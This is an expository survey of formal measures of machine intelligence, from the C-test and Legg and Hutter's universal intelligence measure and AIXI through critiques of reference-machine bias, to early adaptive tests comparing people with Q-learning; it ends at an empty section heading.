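The program's success was consistent with the difficulty values, because Kt reflects the work of searching through all programs on the reference machine, while the Perl program tried only a few families of rules its programmer had put in. With a ready-made routine for constant steps, it needed little more than subtraction to solve an item such as a, d, g, j. In effect, the Perl program was a different reference machine, on which common test series had very short descriptions. An item's difficulty is exact only for a particular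 machine, and a programmer who knows what kind of items to expect can build a solver that finds them easy.

Psychologists use g for the common factor behind people's results on different mental tasks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that machines can do well at series completion, which is closely related to g in people, but that computers at the time were bad at reading distorted letters, which presumably has little to do with g. They conclude that correlations found in people can't be assumed to hold for machines. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, gives the same explanation for programs' success on IQ tests. These tests measure narrow abilities on the assumption that they reflect broad ones, which may be true only of people.

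The Perl program would probably have failed on harder series. But most people would have failed on them too, and another programmer could have added the missing rules. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a contest between examiners and programmers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated users. Designers have to replace these puzzles whenever programs learn to solve them, and some people now struggle with the new ones. If examiners choose items because current machines fail them, the scores measure how people differ from current machines, and the items have to change every few years, which makes scores from different years no longer comparable.

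### The case for universal tests

In 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts put together a set of IQ tests for Watson or any other computer. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers would know the types of test in advance. Only a computer that passed the second could count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

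Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the Perl program had in a sense already done so in 2003, on tests that were new to it. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better model than chess, quiz shows or the Turing test. But human IQ tests rely on much that people share and machines may lack.

Machines also have no natural reference group. People are similar enough for their average score to be informative, but a machine can behave in any way that someone can program. It might, for example, fail every easy item and solve every hard one. Pass rates among machines would therefore depend on which machines the examiner included. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that an item's difficulty had to come from theory, as it does in the C-test.

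But the Perl program had shown that this was not enough, so they also called for universal tests, valid for people, other animals, machines and groups of these, at any level of intelligence. They did not want to replace IQ tests for people, because an examiner who knows what kind of test-taker to expect can use a more precise and efficient test. Only an unknown machine requires a universal one. They expected the need for universal tests to grow as machines approached and then passed human intelligence, citing Solomonoff's 1985 paper.

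A wider range of tasks makes a few ready-made routines less useful, but randomly generated tasks may still share features that a simple program can exploit. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that in preliminary trials some simple algorithms had scored better than people on varied, unfamiliar tasks. They thought that building proper tests would probably take several decades.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already proposed in *Measuring universal intelligence* that such a test should compare successive generations of systems up to and beyond human intelligence, with precision that depends mostly on the time available. They admitted that meeting all their requirements might be impossible. Their anytime test replaces letter series with environments in which an agent acts and receives rewards, an approach they took from Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence.

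## 2005 to 2015: Universal intelligence as a single number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They published a short description of it in 2005 and the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). There they reduced a collection of expert definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics, which gives each agent a single number, its universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon).

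Legg and Hutter considered the C-test a close relative of their measure, since it also grades problems by program length. Their main criticism was that it is passive. Completing a letter series only requires prediction, whereas success in the world also depends on what one does.

### From a sentence to a formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The environment produces the next observation and reward from the same history, possibly with some randomness.

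In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle and the agent guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head in every cycle, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and may change its guess. Legg and Hutter convey the goal only through rewards, as trainers do with animals, because an examiner can't assume that a machine understands instructions.

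Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 640 cycles the explorer overtakes it. Over an infinite future, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the agents.

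The usual remedy is discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If each cycle of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. A different rate would change that horizon, and Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to depend on the choice of rate. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards. The limit also stops one environment with enormous rewards from dominating the overall score.

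The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine. The sum runs over every computable environment that meets the limit on rewards. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

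There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, and saying no loses it. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player will say yes, not knowing that the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player who misses the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours the player who trusts the pattern, even if this sometimes ends badly. The weights favour that player on average, because a game with a plain rule has a shorter program, and so more weight, than the same game with a hidden exception.

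### A worked example

Suppose only three environments existed: a small maze, chess, and a panel of ten buttons, one of which always gives a reward. The specialist is a chess program that acts more or less at random in the other two. The generalist learns by trial and error and plays chess badly. All the numbers are made up, and real programs for these environments would be much longer.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
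|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button panel | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.017** | **0.131** |

The generalist scores nearly eight times as high as the specialist. Perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the specialist's score and would add even less to the generalist's.

### AIXI and the order of agents

Υ is the reward an agent could expect if its environment were chosen at random, with the weights as the odds. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest possible Υ by definition, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment and how well each one fits the history so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest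 expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the complexity K of every environment, and K is not computable. Even if K were computable, there would be far too many futures to work through.

Legg and Hutter also compared several much simpler agents.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks every action with equal probability | Every regularity |
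| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Plays chess | Nearly everything outside chess |
| Basic learner | Usually repeats what has paid best after the current observation | Patterns that depend on earlier steps |
| Learner with memory | Does the same with statistics on the last two cycles | Rewards that require a sacrifice first |
| Learner with foresight | Maximises the next two rewards together | Plans longer than two steps |

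Simple environments show how the three learners differ. In one, the agent receives a reward whenever its action differs from the one before, so it has to remember its last action. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then receive a larger one for sliding down. Climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting for two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident.

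Each learner can exploit the regularities that the one above it exploits, and more, so Legg and Hutter argue that Υ generally rises down the list. They rank Deep Blue's Υ lower than the basic learner's. They admit that the scores of more complex agents are usually hard to compare. They could not place human beings, because much of the brain is specialised for processing what people see and hear. A person's Υ might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

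### Why it appealed as a measure of progress

Unlike an IQ score, Υ depends only on the agent and the reference machine, so it requires no comparison group or judgment about which abilities matter to people. The same scale covers the random agent and AIXI, and an examiner does not need to know how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter argued that basing the measure on computation, which is not specific to any culture or species, also made it less likely to become outdated as technology changed.

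The idea is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs from human-level systems to superintelligence, with "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at its end.

### The objections of 2007

The most obvious objection to Υ is that nobody can calculate it, because nobody can calculate K. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a practical test, and they compared Υ to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people test for many known ones. Those tests would make a poor definition, because someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, Υ can serve as the definition of intelligence while an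 examiner estimates it by testing an agent in a sample of environments. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer repeated the objection in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020), and also called the formula cumbersome and unintuitive.

This is a good reason not to define intelligence by a fixed set of items, as the Perl program's IQ scores showed. But a sample of environments gives only an estimate of Υ, whereas one regularity is enough to prove that a sequence is not random. Nobody can calculate exactly how much weight the untested environments carry. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with Levin's Kt, as the C-test had done. This makes the weights computable but changes the measure by giving slow environments less weight.

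Other critics doubted that the world is computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known law of physics, including those of quantum theory, is uncomputable in the relevant sense. They thought that even if someone discovered an uncomputable process, a computable approximation of the world would still be extremely accurate in most situations. This reply seems sufficient for any real machine. But because AIXI, the theory's ideal agent, is not computable, assuming a computable world excludes any environment that contains it, including those where AIXI would face another AIXI.

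In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) argued that the set of environments was too large. He cited physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information and has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Such a universe can only be in a finite number of states, so Hibbard considered a finite measure more realistic.

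Critics also objected that the definition has the environment supply rewards, whereas people judge internally whether something is good or bad. Legg and Hutter agreed that a more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that judges the results, but for simplicity they included the goal system in the environment. They did not want the agent to control it, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs.

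Using rewards to convey the goal works well enough in an artificial test, since the examiner decides what to reward. But Legg and Hutter note, in discussing tests on animals, that it is hard to separate learning what the task is from solving it. An agent that would do very well after one sentence of instructions has to discover the goal by trial and error, and loses reward while doing so. Hibbard pointed out that the time needed to learn makes this worse, because lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones, where even the best agents learn slowly.

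Legg and Hutter rejected the complaint that Υ ignores understanding and consciousness. They argued that if these make an agent more successful in some environment, they raise its score, and if they don't, they don't matter for building useful machines. They responded similarly to the philosopher Ned Block's argument about a giant look-up table, the kind of machine that Dowe and Hajek had wanted to exclude. They were willing to call such a table intelligent if it did well in enough environments. A later theorem shows that a table storing AIXI's actions over enough time steps can, in principle, come arbitrarily close to the maximum Υ, although nobody could compute its entries.

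Some critics cited the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all optimisation methods do equally well on average over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes equal weights, which Υ does not use. This is correct, but the score therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights. Hibbard later proved a similar theorem for agents. If all finite environments of the same size count equally, and none returns to an earlier state, then every agent has the same score. Across such environments, the past contains no information about the future, so learning does not help.

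The case for favouring simple environments is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Hibbard argued that it makes sense to prefer short programs in Solomonoff's theory, where they are possible answers, but that programs in Υ are questions, and longer ones can be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. He recognised that this is impossible with infinitely many environments, since the weights must approach zero as complexity grows for their total to be finite. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

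### Hibbard's biased machine

Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity and expected that, for highly intelligent agents, switching between simple machines would make little difference. Hibbard (2009) argued that Υ is biased without restrictions on the choice of machine.

His proof starts with any universal machine and any environment μ that he wants to favour. He builds a new machine that reads programs by these rules:

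- The program "1" runs μ.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs whatever follows, exactly as the old machine would.
- Any other program never halts.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program by adding n + 1 bits to it. μ now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2, while all the other environments together weigh less than 2⁻ⁿ. An agent's score is therefore half its expected reward in μ, plus less than 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 20, the agent's rewards in all other environments add less than a millionth to its score.

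In the worked example, with chess as the favoured environment and n = 3, the construction gives chess a one-bit program and makes the other two programs four bits longer, without changing how the agents behave.

| Environment | New program length | New weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button panel | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
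| Chess | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.501** | **0.058** |

The specialist now scores more than eight times as high as the generalist. The invariance theorem still holds, and no program length changed by more than nine bits, but a nine-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 512.

Hibbard also used the construction against AIXI. He described an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour during the first n steps and gives AIXI no reward at any of those steps, while another agent receives the full reward at each one. If most of the reward comes early and the new machine favours this environment, the other agent can score higher than AIXI. This is consistent with the claim that AIXI has the highest Υ, because that claim assumes the agent and the score use the same machine.

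### Leike and Hutter's results

Hutter coauthored the most damaging analysis, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Solomonoff's method of prediction works on any universal machine, and changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a given sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI has no similar protection.

Their main construction begins with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define a trap environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows this policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. They then choose a universal prior that gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

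With ε = 0.01, AIXI initially considers the trap a hundred times as likely as the usual mixture. If it disobeys, it expects about a 99 per cent chance of being in hell, so its expected reward is below 0.01 even if everything goes perfectly otherwise. It will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01.

Experience does not correct this, because both possibilities produce the same observations as long as the agent obeys. The odds stay at a hundred to one, and the agent can find out whether hell exists only by disobeying and risking being sent there. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior" because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

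The policy can be much worse than anything a sensible agent would do. Suppose an agent has to predict a series of random-looking bits, and the policy gets every third one right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will also get a third right, whereas random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on the usual Υ. The usual AIXI can also score close to 0 on a badly chosen Υ on which other agents score close to 1. To show this, they put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent makes AIXI's first move and full reward forever if it makes any other. They also conclude that every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some Υ.

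There is even a machine on which all agents with a fixed lifetime get the same score. Each program on this machine starts with instructions that scramble the agent's actions, and all ways of scrambling them are equally likely, so the agent's choices have no effect on its expected reward.

This is why Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". Nothing in the theory makes one universal machine more correct than another, and the choice can put almost any agent at the top or the bottom of the ranking. Once someone has chosen a machine, the value of Υ does not depend on anyone's opinion.

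Another of their theorems states that no agent can do better than another in some computable environment without doing worse in a different one. Combined with Hibbard's construction, it has an even stronger consequence, which is that no ranking by Υ holds on every machine. If agent A scores higher than agent B on one machine, B must still do better in some environment. Hibbard's method provides a machine that gives this environment a weight of one half and the others almost none, and B scores higher on that machine.

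The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say researchers should consider them unnatural. They still think AIXI may be useful as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen machine. Most agents might get similar scores under different ordinary machines, but Leike and Hutter's results don't guarantee this.

### Repairs and their costs

One response is to make only claims that are true on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a study of agents that learn alongside each other, acknowledges that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, and proves its main theorem for every machine. This works for some general theorems, but an intelligence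 test has to rank agents, and no ranking by Υ holds on every machine.

Limiting a test to prediction gives more protection against the choice of machine, because a prediction doesn't change what happens next and no threat can stop the agent from learning. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor trained with one machine's prior keeps a guarantee of the same form under another's. The guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on c + 4^c · η, where c is the invariance constant and η measures how far the trained predictor falls short of the ideal. Even if c is only 10 bits, 4^c is about a million, so the guarantee may be of little use unless the training was nearly perfect. Two imperfect predictors can also still rank differently under different machines, since a machine that favours one kind of sequence also favours whichever predictor is best at it. Limiting the test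 to prediction also makes it passive again, and Legg and Hutter had wanted to move away from passive tests.

Other restrictions keep the agent's actions but exclude some environments. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. There, a bad prior does no lasting harm to an agent that cares enough about the distant future. But irreversible mistakes are common in real life, and avoiding them is surely part of intelligence.

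Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers as observations and actions, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the examiner can give complex ones more weight than simple ones. Numerical environments would also resemble the physical world more closely, since small changes in an action would usually have small effects. But the measure no longer covers all computable environments, and someone has to choose the language, the limits and the weights.

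Many researchers have hoped to find a natural machine instead. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols. Markus Müller imagined a process that moves from one universal machine to another, and is more likely to move to a machine if a short program can simulate it on the current one. The most frequently visited machines would be the natural ones if the process settled into a stable pattern, but he proved that no such pattern exists.

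*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines a related idea, averaging over all universal machines. This produces the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, so the choice is still arbitrary, but it is now a choice of how to weight the machines. Any class of natural machines must therefore exclude some machines or weightings.

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, accepting only machines with short interpreters to and from it could still allow dogmatic ones. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the lengths of the policy and of the ordinary machine's description, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

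*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for describing other machines, and suggests that people may find it easier to agree on a natural code. That choice would still depend on human judgement. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the first attempt to estimate Υ by sampling, used a small existing programming language as its universal machine. It reports sensible results that stayed much the same after minor changes to the language. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because no other machine was tried.

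Researchers could also fix a machine by convention, as they do with units of measurement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language, but they would have to count the interpreter as prior knowledge. A shared machine would make scores comparable across laboratories and years, but it would not show that the scores measure intelligence, and developers could tune their systems to the environments that the machine favours.

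*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) applies this idea to a new version of the C-test, with a frozen language model as the reference machine. The programs are prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its words. An item's difficulty includes both this length and the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes to reach the answer. "The kings and queens of England" is then a short program for a long list of names, which the simple machine of the original C-test would have had to spell out. In a trial on twelve language models, the share of correct answers fell as the computed difficulty rose (correlation −0.79).

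A language model gives a more plausible measure of what is simple for people and other language models than a minimal computer does. But that measure is learned from human writing, and Hernández-Orallo describes using it as fixing the scale to human culture. An equally capable agent with a different background could find the items rated easy hard. The scale also depends on one version of one model, which examiners would have to keep unchanged for as long as they wanted to compare scores.

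## 2010 to 2013: Practical tests on humans and learning programs

Legg and Hutter's Υ covers infinitely many environments, so it cannot be used directly as a test. Two groups tried to develop practical tests from it. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an adaptive test for people, animals and machines, and in 2011 they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to twenty people and a learning algorithm. That same year, Shane Legg and Joel Veness estimated Υ for several learning programs by testing them in randomly drawn environments.

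Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noted that some optimists expected a machine as intelligent as humans by about 2030. They wanted a set of tests ready by then that would still work afterwards.

### Turning the definition into a finite test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that to make Υ practical, it is not enough to draw a few environments at random, limit the number of cycles in each and replace K with something computable. Under the universal prior, an environment of complexity 1 would come up in half of all draws, and they estimated that the sixteen or so environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. Ruling out repeats helps little, because the sample would then run through the environments almost in order of complexity, starting with the simplest.

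Levin's Kt needed a change as well. It counts a program's running time, but an environment never stops, so its total running time is infinite. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only the longest wait between an action and the response:

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length(p) + log(longest response time in the first n cycles) }

The minimum is taken over all programs p that produce the environment μ. Suppose one such program is 20 bits long and takes up to 1,024 steps to respond, while another is 24 bits long and never takes more than 16. Their totals are 20 + 10 = 30 and 24 + 4 = 28, so if no other program does better, Ktmax is 28. The limit of n cycles is necessary because some environments keep getting slower, such as one that checks in every cycle whether the cycle's number is prime.

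Low complexity guarantees that an environment is easy, but a complex environment may be easy too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one that shows no pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats those cycles for ever. Its program is long because it has to contain all 1,000 cycles, but an agent with a good memory only has to notice the repetition. In another example, an agent can reach a complicated region only by performing one particular sequence of n actions, and everything else is simple. With two possible actions and n = 20, an agent that acts at random has about one chance in a million of finding the region. Such cases weaken the main attraction of the C-test, which was that the examiner knew how hard an item was before anyone tried it.

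Many environments are useless for testing because the agent's actions make no difference. Legg and Hutter's rules allow, for example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 after every later one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept only reward-sensitive environments. At every point in such an environment, there must be two sequences of at most n actions that lead to different total rewards. The agent therefore can't get stuck in a "heaven" or "hell" where its behaviour no longer matters. It can still make mistakes that it can never undo, which they wanted to allow because mistakes in real life often can't be undone either.

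This condition would exclude the hell that Leike and Hutter used five years later to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. But it offers little protection, because a hell in which rewards vary between −1 and −0.99 is still reward-sensitive, and an agent would have almost as much reason to avoid it.

Rewards in the new test run from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, meaning that random behaviour earns 0 on average. In one example, a robot faces three cells with a button for each. Each cycle, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four equally likely arrangements: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black or white-black-empty. The robot earns 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's.

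| Policy | Cycles with white ball | Cycles with black ball | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 2 in 4 | 0 in 4 | 0.5 |
| Always press button 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 4 | −0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 4 | −0.25 |
| Press buttons at random | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 0 |
| Always follow the white ball | every cycle | none | 1 |

If all rewards were positive, an agent that pressed buttons very fast at random would pile up a high total.

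Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also drop Legg and Hutter's limit on the total reward and simply average the rewards. If the total can't exceed 1, the average over n cycles can't exceed 1/n, so in a long test every agent's average approaches 0. But with a simple average, an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop. To prevent this, they count fewer rewards the longer an agent sits idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first 10 seconds of a 40-second session and then stops, only its first 2 rewards count (10 × 10/40 = 2.5, rounded down).

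### The adaptive procedure

An examiner with a fixed amount of time can use many simple environments or a few complex ones. A weak agent would learn nothing from the complex ones, and a strong agent could not show its strength in the simple ones. Psychologists choose a test to suit the candidate, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe could not do that without making the scores incomparable. Their anytime test starts every agent at the same point and adjusts itself by fixed rules.

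The test begins with complexity 1 and a session of one microsecond. Each round works as follows:

- The examiner picks an unused environment at the current level of complexity. If none is left, the level rises by one.
- The agent acts until the session ends, and the examiner computes its average reward r.
- The level of complexity is multiplied by 1 + r/2, so it rises after success and falls after failure.
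- The next session is half as long again, whatever the result.

The score at any moment is the average of the rewards from all the rounds so far. Here are four rounds from the middle of a test, with made-up rewards:

| Complexity | Session | Average reward | Next complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 20 seconds | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| 13.0 | 30 seconds | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| 15.6 | 45 seconds | −0.5 | 11.7 |
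| 11.7 | 68 seconds | 0.2 | 12.9 |

Over these four rounds the agent scores 0.175.

The sessions never get shorter because they only have to grow until they suit the agent's speed. Starting from a microsecond, they reach about a second after 35 rounds, which take three seconds altogether.

But those 35 rounds still count toward the average. Suppose a person needs a second to act and then earns 0.5 in each round's environment. In a 20-minute test she would go through about 50 rounds, but 35 would end before she could act, so she would score about 0.15. A machine with the same skill and microsecond reactions would score 0.5. Because each round is longer than the last, extra time adds few rounds, and she would need seven weeks to reach 0.25. Starting with a one-second round would be fairer to her, but the examiner would then have to know how fast she is.

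Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to count, since a system that acts well immediately seems more adaptable than one that needs hours. They also proposed a version that measures sessions in moves instead of seconds. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on the untimed one is intelligent but slow. Testing such an agent without a time limit could take a very long time.

They made the change in complexity proportional to the reward to prevent a kind of cheating. If the complexity level moved by a fixed step, an agent could score nearly 1 on an easy environment, then deliberately score −0.01 to be sent back down, and repeat this for an average of about 0.5. Under the proportional rule, a reward of 1 raises the level by half, and the agent needs a reward of −0.67 to get back down. The trick still earns an average of 0.17, but only until the easy environments run out.

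A high score is harder to interpret. The average is not adjusted for the complexity at which the agent earned its rewards, and as an agent improves, the procedure gives it harder environments, which tend to lower its rewards again. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe relied on the idea that very complex environments contain many simple patterns, which a good agent would keep exploiting, so its average would settle at a positive value. They had not confirmed that this holds for Ktmax. They expected a random agent to score 0, a person to score above 0 after some minutes and a very fast superintelligence to score above 0 almost immediately, but they could not say how far above 0 the scores would be. The complexity an agent reached might be a better sign of progress, but they reported it only to help explain how the test had gone.

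A superintelligence could also exhaust the environments prepared for the test. An agent that earned the full reward every time would reach environments above complexity 50 after ten rounds. The examiner is supposed to compute the complexities of a large pool of environments in advance, and for a measure like Kt that work roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity.

### People and Q-learning in the same environments

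The theory did not specify which environments to use. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) used a class of environments that are balanced by design. They explain that generating environments freely and discarding the unbalanced ones would take a great deal of computation or even be impossible to compute.

Each environment is a small network of cells, and each action moves the agent to another cell or leaves it where it is. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move around the network. They start in different cells but repeat the same fixed sequence of actions, such as 201210200. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Because the two are symmetric, a random agent's average reward is 0. An agent that works out the sequence can stay close to Good.

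For *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each person took a test of seven environments, which ranged from three to nine cells. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest. The researchers expected all 350 moves to take about 20 minutes.

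The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols. A friendly-looking symbol for Good or a skull and crossbones for Evil would have helped the people but not the machine. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle meant a negative one. Neither the people nor the machine knew at the start which symbol was Good.

The machine was a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, which took the same 20 tests. It keeps a table with an estimate of how well each action pays in each situation, and after every move it corrects one entry:

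new estimate = old estimate + α · (reward + γ · best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the estimates change and γ how much future rewards count. The researchers chose α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35 after trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 random environments. They also shifted the rewards to run from 0 to 2 and started every estimate at 2. With these settings, the first correction raises an estimate if the reward before the shift was above 0.3 and lowers it otherwise. When a situation recurs, an agent that always picks the highest estimate will therefore repeat its earlier move if it was well rewarded and try another if it was not. This habit may be enough when Good keeps going round the same loop.

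The experiment was much simpler than the 2010 test. It was not adaptive, it did not account for speed, and the agents could see the whole network. The environments came from simple random rules rather than a universal programming language.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

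The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither was the effect of the number of cells. Only twenty people took the test, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07 on the difference, so the true human average could be ahead by about 0.05 at most, on a scale from −1 to 1. This rules out a big human advantage on this particular test.

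The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing Good and Evil's sequence with an ordinary file compressor. People and the Q-learning algorithm both tended to earn lower rewards in more complex environments, and both correlations were significant. But complexity explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in rewards for people and 20 per cent for Q-learning. The link may have been weaker for people because they remembered earlier environments, while the algorithm started afresh each time.

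A companion study, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), compared Q-learning with three agents that do not learn. One moved at random, a "follower" stepped onto Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" knew where Good would go next. After 10,000 moves in an eight-cell environment, the random agent averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Q-learning took a long time to overtake the follower.

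Across 300 environments, Q-learning did clearly worse as complexity rose, while the other agents' results barely changed. Complexity measured how hard the pattern was to learn, which did not affect the other agents because the oracle already has the pattern and the follower doesn't use it. A programmer who knows how the environments work can write an agent that doesn't need to learn the pattern, much as the Perl program of 2003 relied on ready-made rules for IQ questions.

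### Why the test failed to separate them

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", and concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They had tuned the algorithm for these environments, their measure of complexity was crude, and Good and Evil never reacted to what the agent did. They suspected that longer sessions would favour Q-learning, which needs many moves to learn. People had already found some of the more complex sequences very difficult.

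Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blamed the universal prior. It favours very simple patterns, and even the complex environments it produces leave no room for rich interaction. They wanted environments in which an agent could build on earlier knowledge, respond to events and deal with other agents. Legg and Veness similarly suggested that the patterns were simple and random, which suits algorithms better than people. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo added that the environments had no noise. They maintained that the same test could still be given to different kinds of agent, but conceded that this test did not measure intelligence properly.

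These explanations are plausible, but they assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score especially well on Υ, so the result might be correct for this kind of environment. Rejecting the result means judging the test by human opinion, which the mathematical definition was meant to replace and which would be little help in ranking superhuman systems.

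### AIQ: estimating Υ from random programs

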